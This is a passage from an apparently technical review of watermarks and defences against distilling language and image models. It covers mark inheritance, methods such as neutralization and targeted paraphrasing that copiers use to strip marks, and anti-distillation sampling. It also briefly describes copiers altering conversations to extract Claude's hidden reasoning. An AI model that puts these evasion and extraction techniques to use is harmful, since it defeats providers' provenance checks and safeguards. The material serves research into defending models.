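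A tester can make up for a detection rate of 36% by generating more images with the suspect model. The detector would flag about seven of 20 images from such a student. If it really flags only 1% of images from a model not trained on marked images, the chance of it flagging seven or more of 20 is about $7\times10^{-10}$.

The 1% results are less conclusive. If a student's true rate were 1.5%, the tester would need about 7,200 images before the expected surplus reached a p-value of $10^{-5}$. Rates rounded to a whole percentage point can't show a difference that small. Text watermarks often leave traces this faint. The latent students may have inherited something, but too little to detect in individual images.

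### How training loses a mark

A latent diffusion student trains on images that an autoencoder has compressed, and this compression can destroy a mark before training starts. The autoencoder keeps the information needed to reconstruct the visible image but drops some of the faintest detail. When Meintz and colleagues compressed and restored images marked with Recipe, the detector flagged only 1% of them, so this mark is lost before the student can learn it.

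The other three marks survived compression, so the students must have lost them during training. Meintz and colleagues attribute this to the noise added to the training images. Heavy noise covers faint patterns, so the network can learn them only from the lightly noised examples. Learning them also does little to reduce the training error. Because that error is squared, a pattern with a hundredth of the image's contrast contributes roughly a ten-thousandth as much error as the image.

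Training also averages over images, because the prediction with the lowest squared error for any noisy input is the average of all the training examples that could have produced it. Suppose the mark adds a pattern $w_i$ to image $i$. Where the student can't tell similar images apart, it learns the average of their $w_i$. A pattern that is the same in all of them survives, but one that lightens a given spot in half of them and darkens it equally in the other half averages to zero there.

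Marks in the starting noise are even harder to transfer to a student, because the student draws its own noise when it generates an image. It can reproduce the mark only if the teacher's marked images share a feature that the detector also responds to. PRC is designed to be undetectable without the key, so a student should find no such feature, for the same reason that it can't learn signature bits in text.

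This explanation is incomplete. The Tree-Ring mark passed to a student trained on noisy pixels but not to one trained on noisy latents. Meintz and colleagues used a process of elimination to find where the mark was lost, but they did not establish why noise damages it more in latents.

### Marks that survive

Some marks survive compression and noise. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) marks the images of Infinity, an autoregressive generator that writes each token as a string of bits. BitMark divides all bit sequences of a certain length into green and red ones, then adds $\delta$ to the logit of any next-bit value that would complete a green sequence. With $\delta=2$, the setting in the main tests, a 50–50 choice becomes 88% to 12%, while the probabilities for a nearly certain bit hardly change.

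Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned two students on 1,000 marked images. The detector flagged 99.7% of the images generated by the first, another copy of Infinity, and 98.9% of those generated by the second, Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latent diffusion model that had lost every mark in the earlier tests. They think BitMark survives because it slightly changes every part of an image, from its broad layout to its fine detail. The fixed green list probably helps too, as a short window does in text watermarks.

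The mark did not measurably reduce image quality. The FID score, the usual measure, compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. It was 33.4 without the mark and 31.1 with it.

A tester should not convert BitMark's score directly into a p-value, because neighbouring bits of an image are related. The score uses the same $z$ formula as for green words. If the bits were independent, 1% of unmarked images would score above 2.3, but in one test of an attack on the mark, the 1% threshold was 6.8. The tester therefore has to measure the false positive rate on real examples.

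Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, returned to the starting noise. They replace the ordinary noise $\eta$ with

$$\eta'=\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta+\sqrt{\alpha}\;A$$

where $A$ is a secret noise pattern that stays the same for every image. With $\alpha=0.5$, as in their experiments, the starting noises of any two marked images have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0. The images therefore tend to share something of their composition, which a student can learn. SERUM also doesn't try to recover the starting noise. Its detector is a small network trained to recognize marked images from their latents.

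They fine-tuned students on 5,000 marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Student | Training method | Student's images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LoRA | 52.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All weights | 77.1% |
| SANA | All weights | 96.8% |

A student that memorizes marked images and reproduces them would make the mark seem easier to inherit than it is. Kociszewski and colleagues therefore reported results for the version of each student with the lowest loss on images it had not seen. This makes the results more convincing, though they set the 1% threshold using unmarked images rather than the outputs of students trained on unmarked images. They call their result the first demonstration that marked images from a diffusion model are radioactive, but Meintz and colleagues had already transferred the Tree-Ring watermark to a student that worked on pixels.

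SERUM makes images somewhat less varied, since all customers' images lean towards the same pattern. The average FID score rose from 17.9 to 19.0. A provider can also give each customer a different combination of patterns. With 9,045 customers, the detectors identified the right customer for 99.8% of unaltered images, but these images came from the teacher, not a student.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*, mark images that already exist, such as an artist's collection. They add a fixed shift $\Delta$ to the high-level features in the middle layer of a diffusion network, which may make a face look slightly older or change its makeup. If $B(x)$ describes how the pixels of image $x$ respond to the shift, the average image changes by

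$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{marked}}]-\mathbb{E}[x]\approx\mathbb{E}[B(x)]\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the same for every image with the same message, so the changes need not cancel out. Radioactive data for classifiers relies on a similar shift of a whole class of images in one secret direction.

The main test used 100 images from a diffusion model fine-tuned with LoRA on marked faces and 100 from the same model before fine-tuning. HMARK's detector classified 98.6% of them correctly, and it worked about as well when the model was fine-tuned on only 1,000 marked images. Images from the fine-tuned models also preserved 95% of the bits of an 8-bit message, which can distinguish 256 customers, but only 69% of the bits of a 32-bit message. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right in either case. The test used a pixel-based model, and Li and colleagues say that latent diffusion may require additional training.

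Recipe scored 50.6% in the same test, no better than guessing, although its mark had carried over from one pixel model to another in Meintz and colleagues' experiment. Meintz and colleagues trained their students from scratch on tiny images, while Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on larger ones. Li and colleagues' version of Recipe also worked poorly, with only 57% of the bits readable in the marked images themselves. Whether a student inherits a mark may therefore depend as much on how the student was trained as on the mark.

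Assuming the wrong false positive rate for HMARK could lead to a false accusation. The detector flagged about 3% of the images from the model before fine-tuning, but about 6% after Li and colleagues had fine-tuned it on unmarked faces. A tester who assumed a rate of 3% and collected 1,000 images from the fine-tuned model would find about 60 flagged instead of the expected 30. That gives a p-value below one in a million for a model that was never trained on marked images. To avoid this, the tester needs to measure the false positive rate on models trained on similar unmarked images.

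The same principle seems to apply beyond images. *RaMark* (2026), which marks generated tables of data, argues that earlier marks fail under retraining because they aren't part of the data's distribution. Its own mark is a wave in the relationships within the data, which a student has to learn in order to generate useful tables.

### Why text is easier

A text watermark has this property from the start because it consists of the choice of words, and a student language model trains by raising the probability of those words. The student can't learn to write like the teacher without also learning word choices such as "coffee".

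Tokens are also easier to recover from text than from images. A detector that tokenizes a passage normally recovers the tokens the model wrote, but an image generator turns its tokens into pixels, and converting the pixels back gives partly different tokens. In RAR, about 65% stay the same. If the preceding token determines the green list, both it and the current token have to survive, which would happen at only about 42% of positions if the errors were independent. In Infinity, only 2.4% of tokens survive but 77% of bits do, which is why Kerner and colleagues marked the bits.

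Language models also share the same words, even when they divide them into tokens differently. Gu and colleagues found that Pythia inherited a watermark from Llama 2 despite this difference. Image tokens, by contrast, are specific to each family of generator, which probably explains why WIAR did not pass between VAR and RAR.

When a student does inherit an image mark, though, the tester needs much less material than for text. One image from Infinity contains hundreds of thousands of bits to score, so a few dozen images can provide as much evidence as hundreds of thousands of words. But every training image in these experiments carried the mark, whereas Sander and colleagues detected text watermarks in students when only 1% to 10% of the training data was marked. An image provider can't assume that its mark would still be detectable at those proportions.

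## 2025–2026: removing the mark before or after training

In most experiments so far, students trained on marked outputs exactly as the teacher produced them. A copier who suspects a watermark can rewrite the outputs before training or correct the student afterwards. Pan and colleagues tested both.

Their teacher was GLM-4-9B-Chat, an open chatbot with 9 billion parameters. It wrote 200,000 questions with short answers, marked with a green list ($\gamma=0.5$, $\delta=3$) or SynthID-Text, using windows of zero, one or two tokens. The students were the original Llama with 7 billion parameters and the newer Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The testers had each student continue web text and looked for the mark in its output. This test used closed-model access and none of the copier's data.

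### Three ways to remove a mark

In ordinary paraphrasing, a program called Dipper rewords every training example without using any information about the watermark. This breaks up many of the word sequences that carry the mark, but some survive, and the student can still learn from those.

Targeted paraphrasing first estimates the watermark's pattern by comparing a student model before and after training on watermarked text. A paraphraser then rewrites the text to avoid the words the watermark seems to favour, and a new student trains on the result.

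Neutralization uses the same kind of estimate but trains the student on the unaltered watermarked answers. Software then counteracts the learned bias whenever the student generates text.

The estimate is possible because knowledge and watermarks depend on different amounts of context. What a student has learned about chemistry affects the word it writes after "the" in a chemistry answer, but not in a recipe. A mark with a one-token window favours the same words after "the" everywhere. Over many passages, the effects of knowledge mostly cancel out and the mark remains. Pan and colleagues found this pattern in 1,000 passages ending in "the". Their method doesn't require the key, the detector, or knowledge of the watermark's exact type or window length.

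The table shows the median p-values for the 7-billion-parameter student.

| Mark and window | Tokens tested | No mark | Mark, no removal | Ordinary paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, none | 3,000 | 0.60 | $3\times10^{-81}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, 1 token | 30,000 | 0.36 | $8\times10^{-79}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
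| Green list, 2 tokens | 1 million | 0.48 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 | 0.999 | $1\times10^{-13}$ | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| SynthID-Text, 1 token | 30,000 | 0.31 | $2\times10^{-28}$ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| SynthID-Text, 2 tokens | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ordinary paraphrasing hid the weaker traces but not the strongest ones. With the one-token green list, paraphrasing reduced the trace from about 19 standard deviations to 5, which is still good evidence.

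Pan and colleagues conclude that the other two methods remove the mark completely, because every p-value stays above 0.01, but their results suggest that neutralization leaves some of it. With the one-token green list, the p-value fell from 0.10 over 10,000 tokens to 0.03 over 20,000 and 0.01 over 30,000, as it would with a small but constant bias. If the trend continued, the p-value would reach $10^{-5}$ at about 110,000 tokens, compared with about 1,500 without neutralization. The test therefore needs many more tokens after neutralization, but still fewer than the 600,000 that Sander and colleagues scored in their closed-model test.

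Neutralization can also overshoot. With the two-token green list, the smaller student's p-value rose to 0.998 over a million tokens, which means its output contained fewer green tokens than expected by chance. This shortage could serve as evidence in a test that checks for too few green tokens as well as too many.

Two of the SynthID-Text results are hard to interpret because text from a model with no mark gave p-values of 0.99 or more. The test is therefore biased towards finding no mark and could miss a remaining trace.

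The smaller student inherited stronger marks, with p-values of $5\times10^{-190}$ for the one-token green list and $2\times10^{-32}$ for two-token SynthID-Text. The larger student didn't detectably inherit the SynthID-Text mark. The two students also differ in age and vocabulary, so size may not be the reason.

### What the students kept

The three methods differ most in how much of the teacher's abilities the student keeps. The next table averages each student's results over the six marks. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and MT-Bench scores open-ended answers out of 10.

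| Student | 7B, ARC-Challenge | 7B, MT-Bench | 1B, ARC-Challenge | 1B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 41.8% | 2.6 | 31.7% | 2.8 |
| Marked text, no removal | 45.1% | 4.1 | 35.3% | 3.0 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 42.6% | 3.2 | 32.8% | 1.4 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 41.0% | 2.7 | 31.2% | 1.2 |
| Neutralization | 45.2% | 4.0 | 35.8% | 3.0 |

On MT-Bench, the larger student kept about a third of its improvement after ordinary paraphrasing, hardly any after targeted paraphrasing, and more than 90% after neutralization. Both kinds of paraphrasing left the smaller student much worse at open-ended answers than it was before distillation. The losses were smaller on a third benchmark, TruthfulQA.

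Dipper probably causes some of this damage, since it dates from 2023 and a better model would lose less when rewriting. The experiment covers only one teacher, two small students and short English answers, so it's unclear how well neutralization would work for a large student trained on long reasoning traces.

### Costs, and not knowing whether it worked

On eight data-centre GPUs, ordinary paraphrasing took 32 hours, targeted paraphrasing 37 and neutralization less than 4. But neutralization slows the student whenever it generates text, by about 7 seconds per 1,000 tokens in this experiment, which would be noticeable in a chatbot.

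Another weakness of neutralization is that it corrects the student's output without changing the student's weights, so a copier who publishes the weights also publishes the inherited mark. A tester could then run the model without the copier's correction software and look for the mark in reading mode. Pan and colleagues didn't try this.

Paraphrasing avoids that problem but requires another capable model. A copier has less reason to copy a leading system if they already have a model that can rewrite its answers without losing anything. If the rewriting model belongs to another provider, that provider's watermark may end up in the training data.

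*MarkTune* (2025) points out that a copier without the key also can't directly check whether the mark is gone. Pan and colleagues partly got around this with a published method that looks for signs of a watermark in a model's responses to specially designed prompts. The score was 0.007 for a student with no mark and rose from 0.09 to 0.17 as they strengthened the teacher's mark. They call the resulting estimate rough, and they tried it only on a green list with no window. A copier might use the method to detect that a strong mark remains, but couldn't use it to rule out detection by a test on a million tokens.

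When Pan and colleagues applied neutralization to students of an unmarked teacher, MT-Bench scores changed only from 4.0 to 4.1 and from 3.2 to 3.1. A copier who doesn't know whether a teacher is marked could therefore use neutralization as a precaution, with little loss of quality.

### Discarding marked data during training

Huang and colleagues tested a different kind of removal in their simulation of 30 participants training a shared model. The server discarded changes to the model that looked unusual instead of averaging everyone's changes. Changes from participants with marked text usually looked unusual. The p-value for the largest model rose from $5\times10^{-24}$ to 0.28. The model's error increased by at most 0.34%, even though about half of the participants the server excluded had no marked text.

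A stronger mark didn't help, because it made the marked changes stand out more and the server caught more of them. This method works only when marked text comes from a minority of separate sources, so a copier with one teacher can't use it, because there is no unmarked majority to compare with. The server in this study also knew what share of sources to expect to be marked.

### Losing the mark by accident

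Copiers also weaken marks through ordinary practice, without any intention of hiding. Some of these practices matter much more than others.

Quality filtering seems to have little effect on whether students inherit the mark. The students in *TextSeal* inherited clear marks even though a filter had removed more than half of the traces. Filtering out wrong or unfinished answers doesn't particularly target the words the watermark favours, so it mainly reduces the amount of marked text.

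Training a student on text from several watermarked teachers weakens each teacher's mark. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from a teacher with a green list and a teacher with SynthID-Text. Over 10,000 tokens, the p-values rose from $4\times10^{-28}$ to $6\times10^{-9}$ for the green list and from $7\times10^{-11}$ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Mixing roughly halved the strength of each trace, so the tester would need about four times as much text. When two teachers used exactly opposite green lists, the marks cancelled and neither was detectable, but providers who choose keys independently are very unlikely to produce such a pair.

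Pan and colleagues also tried larger numbers of teachers with random keys. As the number grew, detection became steadily harder, while the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same. They suggest that enough teachers could make distillation untraceable. If each mark weakens in proportion to its share of the data, detection with ten teachers would require about a hundred times as much text as with one. That would defeat many practical tests, although a trace would still exist.

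Low-temperature sampling can be almost as damaging. A copier might choose it to get more reliable answers, but it leaves fewer word choices for the watermark to influence. *Watermark Basins* applied Sander and colleagues' closed-model test to students trained on mathematical reasoning traces watermarked with a one-token window. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 43% of students when the teacher's temperature was 1.0, 16% at 0.7 and 7% at 0.5. The paper's own test, which doesn't count favoured tokens, held up much better.

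Further training weakens the trace in a student's answers more than in its weights. The same closed-model test flagged about half of the students before further training, but only 15% after fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning traces from other subjects. An open-model test that used the copier's original training data still flagged 82%. Mild compression, which developers use to make models cheaper to run, made almost no difference. Heavier compression halved the detection rate in one case, but also lowered the student's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 50%.

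Translating the teacher's answers, for example to train a Korean chatbot, probably removes most of a word-choice mark because it replaces the words that carry the mark. Pan and colleagues list translation among the known ways of removing marks from passages, but they did not test it on student models.

Providers can also weaken the mark themselves. Pan and colleagues ran their main tests without SynthID-Text's rule against marking repeated windows. When they turned the rule on, the larger student's p-value for the one-token mark rose from $2\times10^{-28}$ to 0.03, because the rule leaves common windows mostly unmarked.

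### Removal tests on reasoning traces

By 2026, researchers were also testing watermark removal on reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* inserts a secret association into 10% of the traces, so that a student model trained on them gives a particular response to a particular trigger. This method doesn't bias the choice of common words.

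The paper reports three attempts to remove the mark: deleting the text around every equals sign (where the association appeared), paraphrasing the traces, and using a distillation method designed to remove statistical watermarks. The mark remained detectable after all three, and paraphrasing made it easier to detect. The third method relies on detecting shifts in word probabilities, but this mark causes none until someone uses the trigger.

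All three attacks also made the students worse at mathematics. The paper presents this as a fundamental trade-off between removing a mark and keeping the teacher's reasoning, but three attacks aren't enough to establish one. Deleting the text around every equals sign would damage almost any collection of mathematical solutions, and the copier in these tests didn't know the wording of the mark. Copiers using neutralization had already greatly weakened other marks without losing much ability.

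### What defenders have proposed

One defence against paraphrasing is to put the mark in a sentence's meaning, which a paraphrase should preserve. *SemTrace* (2026) describes SemStamp, which divides possible sentences into secret regions by meaning and has the model rewrite a sentence until it falls in a favoured region. *SemTrace* marks a document through its factual claims, encoding each bit of the message as a choice between two facts.

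These marks are harder to use in a chatbot. Pan and colleagues object that generating whole sentences and rejecting some of them causes delays, since chatbots normally show each word as they produce it. *TextSeal* left such marks out of its comparison because they need an extra model to represent meaning. It's also doubtful that students learn them, because the trace-rewriting paper describes the transfer of existing sentence-level marks as unreliable.

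Using several keys makes forgery harder but probably gives little protection against neutralization. The copier can compare the student before and after training to measure the keys' combined effect, then apply a correction that cancels it, without knowing which key produced each bias.

Pan and colleagues recommend using a wider variety of token-level watermarks. They tested two variants of the green list that choose the list using only one of the two preceding tokens. Students inherited one variant much more strongly than the ordinary version. For the larger student, the p-value was $3\times10^{-141}$, compared with $2\times10^{-23}$ for the ordinary version. After neutralization, the test detected neither variant. More variety will help only if some of the watermarks don't depend on the last few tokens.

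A mark can also be a habit in how the teacher interacts with users, as in *Asking Back* (2026). When a paraphraser reworded the users' prompts, the share of the teacher's answers that showed the habit fell from 91% to 60%. The paper didn't test rewriting the answers, which a copier would be more likely to do.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts a mark in the choice of solution method, such as whether a geometry proof uses coordinates. The provider only scores answers that the student writes, giving slightly higher scores to the favoured methods, so there are no teacher answers to paraphrase. In the main experiment, students trained with these scores used the favoured methods 15.4 percentage points more often than students trained with ordinary scores.

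Ordinary fine-tuning on conversations hardly changed this difference, which was still 15.2 points afterward. Fine-tuning on a balanced mix of the methods reduced it to 7.2 points, and rewarding the opposite choices reduced it to 1.8. But either approach requires knowing which methods carried the mark. The results suggest that a teacher's written solutions could carry a similar mark, although Li and colleagues didn't test that.

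### Careless, cautious and informed copiers

A careless copier trains on the outputs unaltered, perhaps after filtering them for quality. Whether the provider can detect this copier from the watermark depends mostly on the window size the provider chose. If the green list uses a one-token window, a few thousand tokens of the student's text may be enough. With a three-token window, Pan and colleagues found no clear trace in a million tokens, so the provider would probably need the student's weights or a good record of what the copier collected.

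A cautious copier paraphrases all the outputs and mixes text from several teacher models without knowing how any of it is watermarked. This can hide a weak mark, but the student model may lose much of the ability that made the outputs worth copying. The copier may still be caught if the mark was strong, and has no reliable way to find out beforehand whether that will happen.

In the most common designs, the mark is publicly known to depend on the last few words. A copier who knows this can keep nearly all of the teacher's ability while leaving so little of the mark that a tester may need 70 times as much text to detect it. The provider's best chance is then that the copier publishes the student's weights, or that the outputs also carry a mark that doesn't depend on neighbouring words.

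## 2025–2026: hiding reasoning or making it less useful for training

A watermark helps a provider only after someone has made the copy. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares watermarks to security cameras, which record a theft but don't stop it. Even a perfect test comes too late if the copier has already published the student's weights, because nobody can recall them. It also achieves little against a developer the provider can't realistically sue. Some researchers and providers therefore try to prevent useful copying by hiding the teacher's reasoning traces or altering them so that students learn less from them.

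### Picking tokens that would harm a student

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher samples each token. The method favours tokens that have a reasonable probability under the teacher but would make a student trained on them worse at some task. The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it estimates the harm on a small model of its own, called the proxy.

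Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its error on the task, for example in predicting correct solutions to a large set of mathematics problems. One small training step on token $x$ in context $c$ changes that error by

$$\Delta(x\mid c)=\ell\big(\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P)\big)-\ell(\theta_P)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A positive $\Delta$ means that training on the token makes the proxy worse. If $\theta_T$ are the teacher's weights and $T$ is the temperature, the software draws each token with a probability proportional to

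$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x\mid c;\theta_T)}{T}+\lambda\,\Delta(x\mid c)\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose that after "She poured the", at $T=1$, $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for "coffee" and 0 for the other words. The probability of "coffee" rises from 30% to 54%, while "tea" falls from 60% to 40% and "milk" from 10% to 7%. The arithmetic is the same as for a green list with $\delta=1$, except that the expected harm, rather than a secret key, determines which tokens are favoured.

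Computing $\Delta$ directly would be far too slow. Each time the teacher wrote a token, the software would need a separate training step and a new run of the whole task for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. As the step gets smaller, $\Delta/\eta$ approaches the inner product

$$\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

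The same product also measures how much likelier the token becomes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases its error. The provider can therefore compute $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once, make a second proxy with weights $\theta_P+\epsilon g$, and replace $\Delta$ with

$$\hat\Delta(x\mid c)=\frac{\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The second proxy is a slightly worse version of the first. If it assigns a token a higher probability than the first proxy does, training on that token should push a student towards being worse too. Running each proxy once gives this comparison for every token in the vocabulary.

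Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also spoils the traces by making them more random. Raising the temperature left the student less accurate than before distillation only when it lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still got 70% right.

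That is much better than random noise, but it's still a large loss of accuracy, since a weaker setting in the published examples left the teacher 82% accurate. The traces also become harder to read, which accuracy doesn't measure. With the teacher at 82%, a trace about someone saving for a wallet reads almost normally. At 71%, in a trace about a painter's sales, the teacher repeats the word "fiber" and declines to help with "painting charges" before solving the problem correctly. At 28%, most of the published trace is gibberish in several languages.

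*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where the final answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes hard to read. In its tests, antidistillation sampling sometimes made the teacher switch to another language in the middle of an English problem. A provider that measured only whether answers were correct would miss this problem, even though it would be obvious to customers who read the reasoning.

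A copier who notices the damage can also throw away the affected traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to prevent this by altering only a few influential parts of each trace, chosen with the risk of detection in mind. Other methods rewrite the traces after the teacher has finished them.

### DOGe: retraining the teacher's last layer

DOGe puts the defence into the teacher's weights. It retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits, to minimize

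$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{proxy }i}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the teacher accurate. The second pushes the teacher's token probabilities away from those of $N$ proxy students, but only in the reasoning, not the final answer. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but it describes maximizing the divergence, which requires a minus.)

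This adds no computation when the teacher generates text, whereas antidistillation sampling runs two proxies for every token. The retraining is also short. Li and colleagues used 100 steps on school math problems and found that a second proxy made almost no difference.

The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points for the same DeepSeek teacher and two students with about 1 billion parameters each. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday reasoning questions.

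| Benchmark | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

On these figures, DOGe harms the teacher's performance much less than antidistillation sampling does. The students got worse even at subjects the retraining didn't cover. They also divide words into tokens differently from the teacher, so the defence doesn't depend on a shared vocabulary. The teacher's gains in mathematics may come partly from the extra training on mathematics.

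The paper doesn't make clear, though, what the students' losses are relative to. It defines the comparison model in one place as a student of the undefended teacher and in another as the student before any distillation. With the first baseline, the losses would measure how much DOGe reduces the benefit of copying. With the second, they would mean that copying left the students worse than they started.

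The strength is also hard to set. Li and colleagues used $\lambda=3\times10^{-5}$. At a third of that value, the students' performance dropped only a little, and at about three times that value, the performance of both teacher and students fell to nearly zero. A provider would have to find the right setting again for each new model.

This method also makes the traces less useful to people who read them. In an example that Li and colleagues present as a typical success, the reasoning stays coherent but contains many expressions of doubt and redundant checks. A customer who uses the trace to judge how much to trust an answer would see doubt that training had added to hinder student models. In a rarer failure, the reasoning mixed languages and made no sense, although the answer was right.

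### Reinforcement learning can undo the damage

Both papers measured the students immediately after distillation. A serious copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its correct attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether antidistillation sampling still helps after this step.

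They used three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. (A 10% relative reduction would take a teacher from 80% to 72%.) All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings were almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one that had reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but it also made the teacher nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think that even the 10% reduction would be too much for a commercial service.

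Their explanation is that distillation increases the number of problems the student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. Training on damaged traces can still increase that number, and the student's mistakes disappear during reinforcement learning.

The student had only 0.5 billion parameters and the teacher 1.5 billion, so the result may not hold for large models. Javaheri and colleagues also didn't test DOGe. But anyone proposing such a defence should now test it after reinforcement learning, and I expect many of these defences to do badly.

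Watermarks seem to survive this step better. After reinforcement learning, *Watermark Basins* still detected 86% to 100% of student models at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using an open-model test and the copier's own training data.

### Showing a summary instead of the trace

As a simpler defence, the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google APIs return the final answer in full but only a summary of the reasoning, according to Javaheri and colleagues. This doesn't change how the model reasons, so it doesn't lower accuracy.

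Xu Chao (许超) reports Anthropic's own test of this defense in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while students trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give the score before distillation, so these figures don't show what share of the gain from distillation the summaries removed. Reinforcement learning might also narrow the gap.

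Customers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning lose some ability to check its work, because the summary can leave out the step where a calculation went wrong. Summaries also make debugging harder. If an AI agent edits the wrong file, a short summary may not show whether it misread the instructions or a tool's output. However, Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly keep models from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in their reasoning.

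### Reasoning that customers carry but can't read

Hiding the trace creates a practical problem. In a long task, the model needs its earlier reasoning, but the customer's software sends the conversation back to the API with every request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article, describes how Claude handles this:

1. The API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer can store but not read.
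2. The customer's software sends the block back with the next request, along with the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).
3. On newer models, the API checks that everything before the block is the same as when Claude produced it.
4. If it is, Claude can use the earlier reasoning. If not, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it.

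Anthropic added the check because copiers were altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The check applies to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but for four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026.

On some models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier therefore can't simply continue the same transcripts from an unlinked account. The restriction also protects honest customers, because a transcript they share may contain private information in a block they can't inspect.

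But developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation. Many programs insert reminders, change the available tools partway through a task, or shorten old messages to save space. Anthropic offers replacements for these techniques, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. They can avoid errors by dropping the blocks instead, but this can make Claude write considerably more tokens, which the customer pays for.

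According to Anthropic's developer documentation, developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation should also delete every later thinking block. If the password appeared near the start of a long task, Claude loses nearly all its earlier reasoning. Switching models can also interrupt the reasoning. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

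### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure, that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

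Xu reports that Anthropic also uses classifiers to recognize and block attempts to extract reasoning, and imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and lost meaningful revenue as a result.

Anthropic puts the classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1%. This is how often they wrongly flag legitimate use, not how often a test wrongly identifies a model as a copy. If the rate applies to each request, the classifiers could block just under 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false positive rate below 0.1%, so some customers pay for legitimate requests that go unanswered.

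A fall of 90% or more would be a large practical success, and no watermark can offer a comparable reduction. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so the figures may miss copiers who have learned to avoid its classifiers. The figures also cover only reasoning, and copiers can still collect answers and summaries. Anthropic warns that copiers may move to providers with weaker defences.

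### What still reaches the copier

*Watermark Basins* cites 2026 research in which outsiders recovered hidden reasoning from providers' encrypted blocks. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) and Javaheri and colleagues both found that someone copying a model can expand its answers and summaries into useful training data.

The first weakness may be temporary, because providers can repair their encryption and checks, and Anthropic has tightened its own. The second is harder to fix because, as Javaheri and colleagues point out, a mathematician and someone copying the model may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would hurt both. Competition also discourages providers from withholding much, since customers can switch to another provider.

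Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in two other approaches. A provider can refuse requests on dangerous subjects. Anthropic does this with some cybersecurity questions, and the refusals reportedly foiled one attempt to copy its model's cybersecurity ability. A provider can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. This is difficult when copiers spread their requests over many accounts, as Anthropic reports they did in extraction campaigns.

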